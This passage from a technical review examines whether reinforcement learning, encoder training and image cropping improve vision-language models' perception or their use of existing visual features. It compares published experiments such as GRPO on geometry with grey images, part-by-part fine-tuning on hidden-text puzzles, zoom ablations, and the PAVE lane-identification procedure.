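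Even a genuine recovery does not establish a perception failure as defined here, because a caption can also correct a use failure in which the model cannot put into words what its features contain. For example, Gideoni and colleagues' version of LLaVA called a pizza a pie even though its encoder could already tell the two apart, and a caption containing the word "pizza" would have corrected it. PARA's perception figure therefore includes such use failures.

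Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B with reinforcement learning. They report smaller gains on benchmarks where better descriptions had recovered more of the failures, and larger gains where stronger reasoning covered more of the recoverable failures. They present this as a trend across benchmarks, not a prediction for any single task.

The trend is fragile because it rests on seven benchmarks and depends mostly on one of them, MATH-Vision. In the published GRPO scores, the correlation between relative gain and the share recovered by better descriptions is −0.65 for the smaller model and −0.48 for the larger. Without MATH-Vision, both correlations are close to zero. Using relative gains also exaggerates that benchmark's weight, since the smaller model's rise from 13.5% to 18.1% counts as a 34% improvement.

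The individual scores support the conclusion more directly. GRPO raised the smaller model's MATH-Vision score by 4.6 points and the larger model's by 6.8. On PerceptionBench, which requires little reasoning, it lowered the smaller model's score by 1.4 points and raised the larger model's by 0.9.

### Learning geometry from grey pictures

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, tested more directly whether RLVR teaches a model to look at images. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems with the vision encoder frozen. One version got the real diagrams, while the others got a caption, no image, or a plain grey picture instead. They then tested every version with the real diagrams.

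They also tested each version on pairs of pictures that share a question but differ in one fact that changes the answer. A pair counts only if the model gets both right, so a model that ignores the pictures and gives the same answer twice scores zero. In some pairs an arrow marks the point whose value the model must read, while in others the question only names the point and the model has to find it. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

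| Training images | Geometry problems | Reading a marked point | Finding and reading a named point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagrams | +23.8 | +14.3 | +1.8 |
| Captions instead | +17.1 | +10.7 | +0.6 |
| None | +13.7 | +10.8 | −1.3 |
| Grey pictures | +12.5 | +13.8 | −2.8 |

Training on grey pictures produced about half of the gain on geometry, and 78% of it in a 7-billion-parameter model. The models trained on grey pictures still needed the diagrams at test time, since their scores barely rose without them. They had apparently become better at working from visual information they could already extract. The models hardly improved at finding a named point under any of the four conditions.

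Longer training could make this worse. In two runs of 400 steps on real diagrams, this time with the encoder trainable, geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to 41%. Ye and colleagues caution that these runs also changed the data filter and the reward, so the trainable encoder may not have caused the decline.

### Questions that require looking

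The second half of the study uses different questions, each about a picture of labelled points on a coordinate grid. A typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. The question doesn't name the point, so the model must find it before reading its position. Without the picture, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model was right on only 0.3% of attempts.

Ye and colleagues trained this model on 2,880 such questions with ordinary GRPO, keeping the encoder and connector frozen. The training pictures had 8 or 12 points. On new pictures with 20 points, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. Replacing the test pictures with grey ones reduced accuracy to zero.

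A model trained on grey pictures gained nothing here, but that control is weaker than it seems because the model could hardly ever answer correctly during training and so received almost no reward for right answers. A better control kept the real pictures and added a caption that often contained the answer. By the end of its 30 steps, this model earned as much reward as the one without captions. But when tested on pictures alone, it gained only 12 points, compared with 32 for the models trained without captions. The reward and the pictures were the same, so the difference must come from whether the model needed the pictures to earn the reward.

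The skill carried over to related tasks. Accuracy at finding and reading named points rose from 76.8% to 94.8% on pairs built before the training set existed. However, after 30 steps of training on only the new kind of question, accuracy on a broad set of ordinary visual questions fell from 50.9% to 41.9%. When the new kind made up only a third of the training questions, the model kept most of the gain and scored 51.9% on the ordinary ones.

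The encoder and connector were frozen, so the improvement must come from better use of existing features. This is among the clearest evidence that RLVR can repair failures to use visual features, although the experiment used coordinate grids, which are far simpler than photographs. Ye and colleagues propose testing natural images next.

### More attempts or more training

A model may have been able to answer a question all along, only rarely. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves in at least one of $k$ attempts. If its chance of being right on one attempt is $p$, its chance of solving the question within $k$ attempts is

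$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a test and a 1% chance on each of the rest. It averages 30.5% with a single attempt per question, but with 256 attempts it solves about 96% of the questions. RLVR might raise the first half to 100% and push the second half to zero, because few groups of sampled answers there contain a right one. The trained model would then score 50% however many attempts it gets, which is better than before with one attempt but worse with 256.

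Wu and colleagues' evidence for this pattern, described earlier, comes from language models working on text. It may not hold for images, where errors can come from the visual features as well as the reasoning. Ye and colleagues leave open whether RLVR develops new abilities or makes existing ones easier to bring out.

Their own data allow part of this comparison for images. Before training, they sampled 16 answers from the base model for each coordinate question. The base model's pass@16, the share of questions with at least one right answer, was at least 92.9%. After 30 training steps, the trained models were right on about 97% to 99% of single attempts at the same questions. This suggests that training mostly made the models more reliable on questions the base model could already answer some of the time.

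But when the answers are short, a high pass@k is weak evidence that the base model could see what the question asks about. The coordinates in these pictures take only 14 values, so 16 random guesses would include the right one about 69% of the time. For "Is this a road or a river?", eight random guesses would include the right answer 99.6% of the time. A fairer version of pass@k would require each attempt to be right on both pictures of a matched pair, such as a wet road and a river that looks like it.

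### Rewarding the description as well as the answer

Ordinary RLVR gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model correctly describes a road in an image but then reasons incorrectly and answers "river", the update makes the correct description less likely too. Several methods therefore add a separate signal for perception.

*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model describe the image before it reasons and answers. The same model then tries to answer the question from the description alone, and the description is rewarded if the answer is correct. MIRL, whose data-processing argument was discussed earlier, rewards descriptions whose words depend strongly on the image. It generates ten descriptions per question, keeps the six that score highest and completes each twice.

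Chen and colleagues' method, PeBR-R1, trains perception in a separate stage after supervised fine-tuning. The reward in this stage measures how well the model's description matches the image, as scored by a CLIP-type model, and how many keywords it shares with a stronger model's description. The final answer doesn't affect the reward. The model then goes through a stage of ordinary RLVR.

All three studies compare their method with RLVR that rewards only answers and their format. The scores are percentages, averaged over seven benchmarks for Vision-SR1 and six for MIRL. The PeBR-R1 scores come from MathVista alone.

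| Method | Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | With perception signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vision-SR1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| Vision-SR1 | MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| MIRL | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| PeBR-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.2 | 73.9 or 74.3 | 76.0 |

Chen and colleagues report two slightly different scores for the ordinary version, which also had the initial fine-tuning. The perception signal adds 0.5 to 3.5 points over ordinary RLVR. Yang and colleagues retrained Vision-SR1 on the newer Qwen3-VL models and found similar margins over GRPO of 1.4 points at 2 billion parameters and 1.2 at 4 billion.

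Perception-R1 rewards a model for matching visual annotations from a proprietary model. In Li and colleagues' tests it averaged 45.2%, 3.7 points above untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They couldn't retrain it on their own data because the annotations are undisclosed, so its score does not show what the perception reward added to ordinary RLVR.

The larger gains over the untrained models are partly an artefact of testing. Li and colleagues report that untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 25.5% on MMMU and 27.1% on HallusionBench, a test of illusions and hallucination. Ye and colleagues measured the same model at 50.6% on MMMU's multiple-choice questions and 59.8% on HallusionBench. After ordinary RLVR, Li and colleagues' model scored 49.5% on MMMU, little if any improvement on Ye and colleagues' starting score, and 67.4% on HallusionBench. Differences in the prompts or in how the software reads answers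 probably explain much of the gap between the two sets of starting scores, and training can teach a model to fit a particular test's format.

MIRL's results support the same conclusion. A version trained with only the reward for image-dependent descriptions, and none for right answers, still averaged 68.8%, 14 points above the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues say this reward mainly stabilises training and helps the model learn the required format.

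### Better descriptions or better sight

The evidence for improved perception is strongest on tests where the image contradicts what the model would expect. On ViLP, the benchmark with the cube-shaped soccer ball, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 45.1% to 51.3% with ordinary RLVR and to 52.6% with Vision-SR1. The perception reward added only 1.3 points, but both trained versions seem to have relied less on the usual answer, though some of this gain may also come from format.

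Li and colleagues also count "language shortcuts", cases in which a model answers correctly although its description of the image doesn't contain enough information for another model to reach the same answer. They report that the self-reward reduced the average rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 10.1% to 9.8%, but the seven published rates average 8.7% both with and without the reward. For the smaller model, the average falls from 9.1% to 8.4% by the same calculation. Some of these cases may not be shortcuts, because a model can use a detail in the image without mentioning it.

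PeBR-R1's perception stage raised MathVista accuracy from 69.8% to 71.4% before the model received any reward for correct answers, so practice at describing images helped it answer questions. An earlier version without a length penalty wrote longer descriptions but scored 69.1%, slightly below the starting accuracy, so a model can evidently mention more keywords without perceiving more. The stage used only questions that the model already answered correctly in all eight attempts, so it is better suited to strengthening existing perception than to teaching distinctions the model lacks.

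Yang and colleagues try to train attention directly. Their method, GRAD, takes the best answer in each group and trains the model to attend to the same parts of the image when it produces the worse answers. GRAD averaged 2.9 points more than GRPO on Qwen3-VL-2B and 2.5 more on Qwen3-VL-4B. On PerceptionBench it beat GRPO by 3.1 and 2.2 points, but the larger model still scored only 27.9%. GRAD also requires some answers in a group to receive higher rewards than others, so it cannot help when all eight answers are "river".

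RealWorldQA, which includes photographs taken from vehicles, is the closest of these tests to the wet road. Li and colleagues report results on it for three models, and Zhang and colleagues for one. In all four cases, the model trained with ordinary RLVR scored 0.6 to 2.4 points below the untrained model. Adding the perception signal brought the score back to within a point of the untrained model's. The test has about 700 questions, so differences this small could be due to chance. The results show neither the large gains seen in mathematics nor any sign that the models learned to see more in street scenes.

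These results are easier to explain if the models learned to make better use of visual distinctions they already encoded than if they learned new ones. Ye and colleagues froze the encoder, so new visual features cannot have caused the gains in their experiment. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, so the visual features may have changed. Finding out how much that mattered would require training the encoder and the language backbone separately.

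Ye and colleagues' design suggests a more promising way to train a model on the wet road example than adding more ordinary questions. Developers could match photographs of wet roads with rivers of similar shape and colour and ask the same question about both, so that answering "river" every time would earn half the reward. They could start with a choice between the two words, since a model with a 40% chance of choosing "road" gives both answers in about 98% of groups of eight responses, and later ask for a free description. If the frozen features contain the white line, training would reward the model for finding it. If accuracy on new pairs stays at 50% after long training, the more likely explanation is that the features lack the distinction.

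## Experiments that change the visual side of the model

Most of the tuning experiments described so far either froze the vision encoder or trained it together with the rest of the model. With either design, researchers can't tell whether an error persists because of the training method or because of which part of the model was updated. They can separate the two by training copies of one model on the same examples and updating a different part of each copy.

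### Training one part at a time

In *Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built four sets of puzzles that people can read from a picture but would struggle to describe in words. In the hidden-text images, the objects in a scene form letters that appear when the picture is small. The 3D captchas show rotated, curved characters in perspective, the colour-blindness images hide a character among coloured dots, and the last set fuses several Chinese characters into one. Fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored between 0% and 2.5% on every set. Even with 32 attempts per image, none solved more than 5% of any set.

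Gao and colleagues then used SFT to train different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on three of the puzzles. In *The Percept-V Challenge*, Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with the same model and 60,000 generated images of simple coloured shapes. Their 30 tasks include counting circles, matching outlines and solving mazes. The table gives accuracy with one attempt per image.

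| Part trained | Hidden text | 3D captchas | Colour-blindness images | Simple shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18.1% |
| Connector | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 25.3% |
| Language backbone | 0% | 0% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Vision encoder | 86.7% | 94.0% | 87.3% | 75.8% |
| Encoder and connector | 82.0% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 76.4% |
| All three | 90.0% | 95.3% | 77.3% | 84.3% |

Training only the backbone raised accuracy on the simple shapes by 64 points, so the frozen features must already have contained most of the information these tasks need. The original errors were largely failures to use that information, even though the tasks look like pure tests of perception.

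Training only the encoder worked almost as well on the shapes, even though the old features were good enough. The success of encoder training on the puzzles therefore doesn't prove that the old features lacked the answer. Backbone training gives stronger evidence of a perception failure on the puzzles, because it achieved almost nothing with the same examples. Its progress also levelled off early, so more training of the same kind probably would not have helped. The features might still contain the letters in a form that the backbone cannot easily learn to read, but in practice the frozen encoder was the obstacle.

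Gao and colleagues also place much of the blame on the connector, which they argue discards spatial detail when it converts features into a form suited to text. They bound the error by

$$L\,(\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}+\varepsilon_{\text{proj}})$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{enc}}$ is how far the encoder's output is from an ideal representation for the task, $\varepsilon_{\text{proj}}$ is how much of that output the connector loses, and $L$ is a constant. This is an upper limit, so it cannot show that the error has to be large. Some error is unavoidable if two images with different answers produce exactly the same vector, as with the 100 road and river photographs, but similar vectors are not enough. Their own experiment also counts against the connector. When they trained only the encoder, the original connector passed on enough information for 87% to 94% accuracy.

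The reinforcement learning experiment is less informative because it used OCR-VQA, a dataset of questions about text in images, instead of the puzzles. Gao and colleagues ran GRPO on different parts of the model, with and without first training it to imitate answers from Claude 4 Sonnet. Training the encoder alone did about as well as training everything. But their SFT runs on OCR-VQA worked about equally well whichever parts they trained, so this dataset is poorly suited to finding a bottleneck.

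Training with GRPO directly on the puzzles would have earned very little reward, since the untrained model solved only one of the 150 hidden-text images in 32 attempts.

### The same weights with a smaller picture

Models can read hidden text without extra training if the picture is small enough. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 112 generated scenes that each contained a hidden word or object. At full size, the models identified 0% to 5.4% of the hidden items. Shrinking the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels raised accuracy to between 91% and 100%. Telling the models to zoom or adjust the contrast did not help, nor did most actual changes to brightness and contrast.

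The encoder and backbone can evidently recognise the word, but they fail to do so when the picture is full-size. In a large picture, each patch shows part of a building or a tree, and the letter appears only in the arrangement of many patches. Gao and colleagues also found that accuracy on hidden text rose as they shrank the images. Their encoder training therefore overcame a limit that shrinking the images can also overcome.

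*ArmorOCR* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself. The frozen copy received the correct text and a resized, stretched, rotated, flipped or compressed version of the picture, while the copy in training received only the original picture. This raised accuracy from 29.8% to 46.8% on the paper's benchmark of text that is hard for models to read. Without the altered views, accuracy reached 34.7%, and ordinary SFT on the same 50,000 examples reached 32.9%. A further round of GRPO brought the model to 57.1%, compared with 45.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and 35.0% for Kimi K3.

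### Images unlike the training images

Gao and colleagues report that the gains from training the encoder did not carry over to tasks with different visual styles. They suggest that the encoder memorised patterns specific to each puzzle. ArmorOCR's gains also carried over poorly to some kinds of image. Its accuracy on text blended into AI-generated scenes rose from 5.7% to 82.9% on Cao and colleagues' own benchmark, but its accuracy on the AI illusions in another benchmark rose only from 0% to 8.2%. The two benchmarks score answers differently, which may explain part of the gap. The gains did carry over to a third benchmark's synthetic images, where accuracy rose from 12% to 68%.

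The experiments with simple shapes show the same problem on the language side. After Ghosh and colleagues trained the backbone alone, its accuracy on CV-Bench, a test that includes real photographs, fell from 73.9% to 58.9%. Training all three parts instead raised it slightly, to 77.6%. Training the backbone with LoRA, which changes far fewer parameters, gave 75.2% on the shapes and 76.7% on CV-Bench. The large drop was therefore a side effect of one training method, but no version gained more than about four points on CV-Bench.

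An encoder trained on pairs of wet roads and rivers might likewise learn how reflections look in one camera's pictures and fail on another's.

### How SFT and preference tuning change the features

In *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) compared how SFT and DPO, which they count as reinforcement learning in the title, change the encoder. They updated every part of a VLM with one method or the other, using the same 20,000 images, questions and preferred answers. They then took the encoder out of each tuned model and trained a linear probe to classify ImageNet photographs from its features. Encoders tuned with DPO scored about two points higher than those tuned with SFT. With a CLIP encoder, DPO also scored about one point higher at labelling individual patches.

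A separate experiment compared GRPO with SFT for training Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Features from the GRPO-trained model scored 1.9 points higher than those from the SFT-trained model on ImageNet and 1.8 points higher on the patch test. The whole GRPO-trained model also averaged 3.1 points higher on questions about images.

Song and colleagues suggest that contrasting a good answer with a bad one directs the training signal to the relevant part of the image. In their examples, DPO's signal to the encoder was more concentrated there than SFT's. However, DPO also learns from rejected answers, which SFT never receives, so the two methods had somewhat different information. These gains apply only when training updates the encoder.

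### Better, larger and combined encoders

The same study compares the resources needed for different ways of improving a VLM's vision. Song and colleagues trained encoders inside a VLM, first on about 3 million examples and then with DPO. They call this recipe PIVOT. They then froze each improved encoder, attached it to a new 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and trained the connector and language model. The table compares PIVOT with using a newer encoder, a larger encoder, or two encoders at once. The vision-centred tests are those that depend most on visual detail.

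| Encoder | Encoder parameters | Average score | Vision-centred tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 1 | 400 million | 50.9 | 49.8 |
| SigLIP 1 with PIVOT | 400 million | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| SigLIP 1 and DINOv2 | 700 million | 49.4 | 46.5 |
| SigLIP 1 and ConvNeXt | 1.25 billion | 51.4 | 49.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 400 million | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| SigLIP 2 with PIVOT | 400 million | 55.6 | 52.4 |
| SigLIP 2, larger version | 1 billion | 53.9 | 51.9 |

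PIVOT, which trains the vision encoder inside a VLM using DPO, improved SigLIP 2 by 3.2 points, more than making the encoder two and a half times larger did. The training took 18 hours on eight H100 processors, less than 1% of the computation needed for ordinary encoder pretraining. Most of the gain came from training inside a VLM, since a version with SFT instead of DPO gained 2.2 points. Scores rose much more on reading text and charts (7.3 points) than on vision-centred tests (1.8 points).

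Adding a second encoder lowered the vision-centred score in both combinations, though only slightly with ConvNeXt. An encoder such as DINOv2 may well capture details that CLIP-type encoders lose, but the connector and backbone still have to learn to use them.

*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that replacing CLIP with a larger encoder in LLaVA-1.5 raised accuracy on fine-grained classification by 4.5 points, but on general questions by only 1.2. The fine-grained gain depended on enough pretraining to connect the new encoder to the language model. A better language model added 7.5 points on the fine-grained tests and 7.7 on the general ones. Part of that gain may come from knowledge of names, which matters more for identifying bird species than for identifying roads and rivers. In *GranViT* (2025), further training for fine detail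 raised perception scores by 1.3 to 5.3 points, depending on the encoder.

A more fundamental change is to give the encoder the question while it processes the image. A question about the road surface could then change which details the features retain. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) tests this approach by inserting the text at different depths in the encoder. Inserting it at the first layer gave the best score, 69.5, on MMVP, the benchmark of CLIP-blind pairs.

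### What a zoom adds

Cropping and enlarging part of an image does not change the model's weights, but it removes the background and gives the region more patches. If the software shrank the original image, a new crop from the full-size version also restores lost pixels. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated these effects in three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They took questions that a model answered wrongly at first but correctly with a zoom on the relevant region, then tried changes that required less computation.

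When the first view had one-seventeenth as many pixels as the original image, enlarging the pixels the model had already received fixed 47% to 73% of these errors, while enlarging a random region fixed 1% to 3%. Depending on the benchmark, 23% to 50% of the errors needed pixels from the original image. When the first view had a quarter as many pixels as the original, that share fell to between 12% and 23%.

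Enlarging a picture spreads a detail over more patches, which may help the encoder preserve it, even though it adds no information about the scene. Ge and colleagues also gave the backbone a second copy of the region's original features, without running the encoder again. Combined, this change and two similar ones that kept only those features fixed 4% to 19% of the errors. Most of the errors therefore look like perception failures that a new run of the encoder can repair. This isn't conclusive, because the original features might have contained the detail in a form the backbone could not read.

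Zooming can also require far fewer visual tokens than raising the resolution of the whole image. On V*, a benchmark about small objects, the models scored 48% to 59% with the smallest first view. At full resolution, the two Qwen models scored 79% to 84% but needed roughly 17 times as many visual tokens. Adding a crop to the smallest view only about doubled the tokens, and accuracy reached 91% to 95%. However, the researchers supplied the location of each object, which a model working alone would have to find.

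How much a crop helps depends on which part of the image it keeps. In *Look Where It Counts* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 70.4% of questions about objects' attributes without a crop, 71.4% with a random crop and 85.2% with a crop selected by an automatic measure. On questions about relative position, it scored 80.3% with the selected crop but 72.4% with a tight crop around the objects, because the tight crop removed the surroundings. *Learning to Look Again* (2026) trains a network to choose crops and reports a rise from 52.3% to 64.3% for InternVL2.5-8B across six benchmarks. The best of three other cropping methods reached 57.2%.

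Crops do little for questions about a whole scene. *C²-Routing* (2026) reports that removing its cropping step lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 4.6 points on tasks about local detail but by only 0.1 on tasks that need the wider context. Ghosh and colleagues' pictures of shapes were already large enough, so doubling the size of the whole image raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy only from 54.8% to 55.6%.

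Reinforcement learning can train a model to request image crops itself, but higher scores don't necessarily mean that the crops are correcting errors. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen models throughout such training, with and without the cropping tool. Most of the improvement also appeared without the tool. Training mainly reduced the errors that the tool caused, and the models made limited progress in using crops to correct errors they made without them.

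A model can also learn to answer without zooming in. *ZoomGain* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on questions about details that appear in a caption of an enlarged region but not in one of the whole image. With 9,000 examples, Qwen3.5-4B gained an average of 6.2 points on three difficult benchmarks outside the training data. The gain fell by about half when the questions could concern anything in the enlarged region, so selecting hard-to-see details mattered.

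### More views or a better procedure

A second photograph can supply evidence that a crop of the first cannot, provided the model matches the two images correctly. PAVE, a system by Liu and colleagues, is designed to use satellite images and street photographs to identify every lane on a road leading into a junction, in order, and the turns each lane allows. They tested it on 44 such roads at 11 junctions in Tempe, Arizona, without changing the models' weights.

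In PAVE, software prepares a rotated, enlarged satellite crop of each road, marked with rulers. The model traces the lane boundaries on the crop. In a separate request, it counts the lanes from the satellite and street images without access to its trace. If this count is higher than the number of traced lanes, or a lane has an implausible width, the model traces the road again. Software then draws the traced lanes on both kinds of image, and the model decides which turns each lane allows. The system removes or adds a lane only if another reading supports the change.

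| Share of layouts exactly right | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| One request, satellite image | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| One request, satellite and street images | 50.0% | 49.2% |
| PAVE, first reading of lanes and turns | 83.3% | 78.0% |
| PAVE, final result | 90.9% | 85.6% |

Claude's three runs with PAVE scored between 88.6% and 93.2%, on average 36.4 points higher than a single request with the satellite image. The first reading of lanes and turns accounted for about 29 of those points, and the later checks and corrections added the other 7.6.

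Extra images alone do not explain the gain, since adding street photographs to the single request lowered both models' scores, though Claude's drop was small enough to be due to chance. Street photographs may still help, because all the views in this test shared one sheet, which left fewer pixels for each. PAVE uses street photographs at a larger size.

The separate lane count shows more clearly what helped. Claude counted the lanes correctly on 86.4% of the roads when it looked at one road at a time, with larger images but no trace, compared with 64.4% for a single satellite request. It got only 48.5% of full layouts right at that stage, because it reported only turns that painted arrows showed. Traced lanes, rules about turns and the direction of each exit came later, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Traffic rules cannot explain most of the gain, since a table of common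 rules got only 19 of the 44 layouts right even with the correct lane counts.

Most of PAVE's gain therefore comes from the procedure, if that includes showing each road separately and at a larger size. Claude's weights did not change, so many of its original errors were not caused by fixed limits of the model. The procedure takes about 18 times as many requests, and Claude used around 2.4 million tokens per junction. Because there were only 11 junctions, the 95% interval for Claude's gain is wide, from 15 to 55 points.

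### Remedies for the wet road

The right remedy for the photograph of the wet road depends on at what stage the white line disappears. Suppose the photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and the line is 24 pixels across. Shrinking the photograph to 336 pixels leaves the line two pixels wide. Enlarging the relevant quarter of the small copy widens the line to eight pixels but adds no detail. If the original line is only four pixels across, shrinking reduces it to a third of a pixel and may erase it, in which case only a new crop from the original can bring it back.

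The table separates that loss, which occurs before the encoder runs, from perception failures and use failures.

| Remedy | Shrinking erased the line | Perception failure | Use failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the backbone | No | No | Yes, if the examples require the line |
| Train the connector | No | No | Yes, if the connector loses the line |
| Train or replace the encoder | No, at the same resolution | Yes | Possibly, if the new features are easier to read |
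| Enlarge the small copy | No | Often | Sometimes |
| Crop the original photograph | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Add a photograph from another angle | Yes, if it shows the line clearly | Yes, if its features show the line | Only if the model uses the new evidence |
| Ask about the markings and edges separately | No | Only if it includes a better view | Often |

Developers can test crops first because they require no training. Suppose a model mistakes a road for a river in an image that has been shrunk. If enlarging the part of the small copy that shows the road corrects the answer, but enlarging a random region does not, the small copy still contains enough detail to identify the road. If only a crop from the original image corrects the answer, shrinking removed that detail, and training the encoder on small copies would not help. Developers should also run the same tests on real rivers to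 check that cropping does not make the model call them roads.

The crop should include both edges of the road, because a close view of the shining surface alone could look even more like water. If the model has already mistaken the road for a river, it may never request this crop, because lane markings are irrelevant to a river. A fixed procedure like PAVE's avoids this problem by examining the surface and both edges regardless of the first answer.
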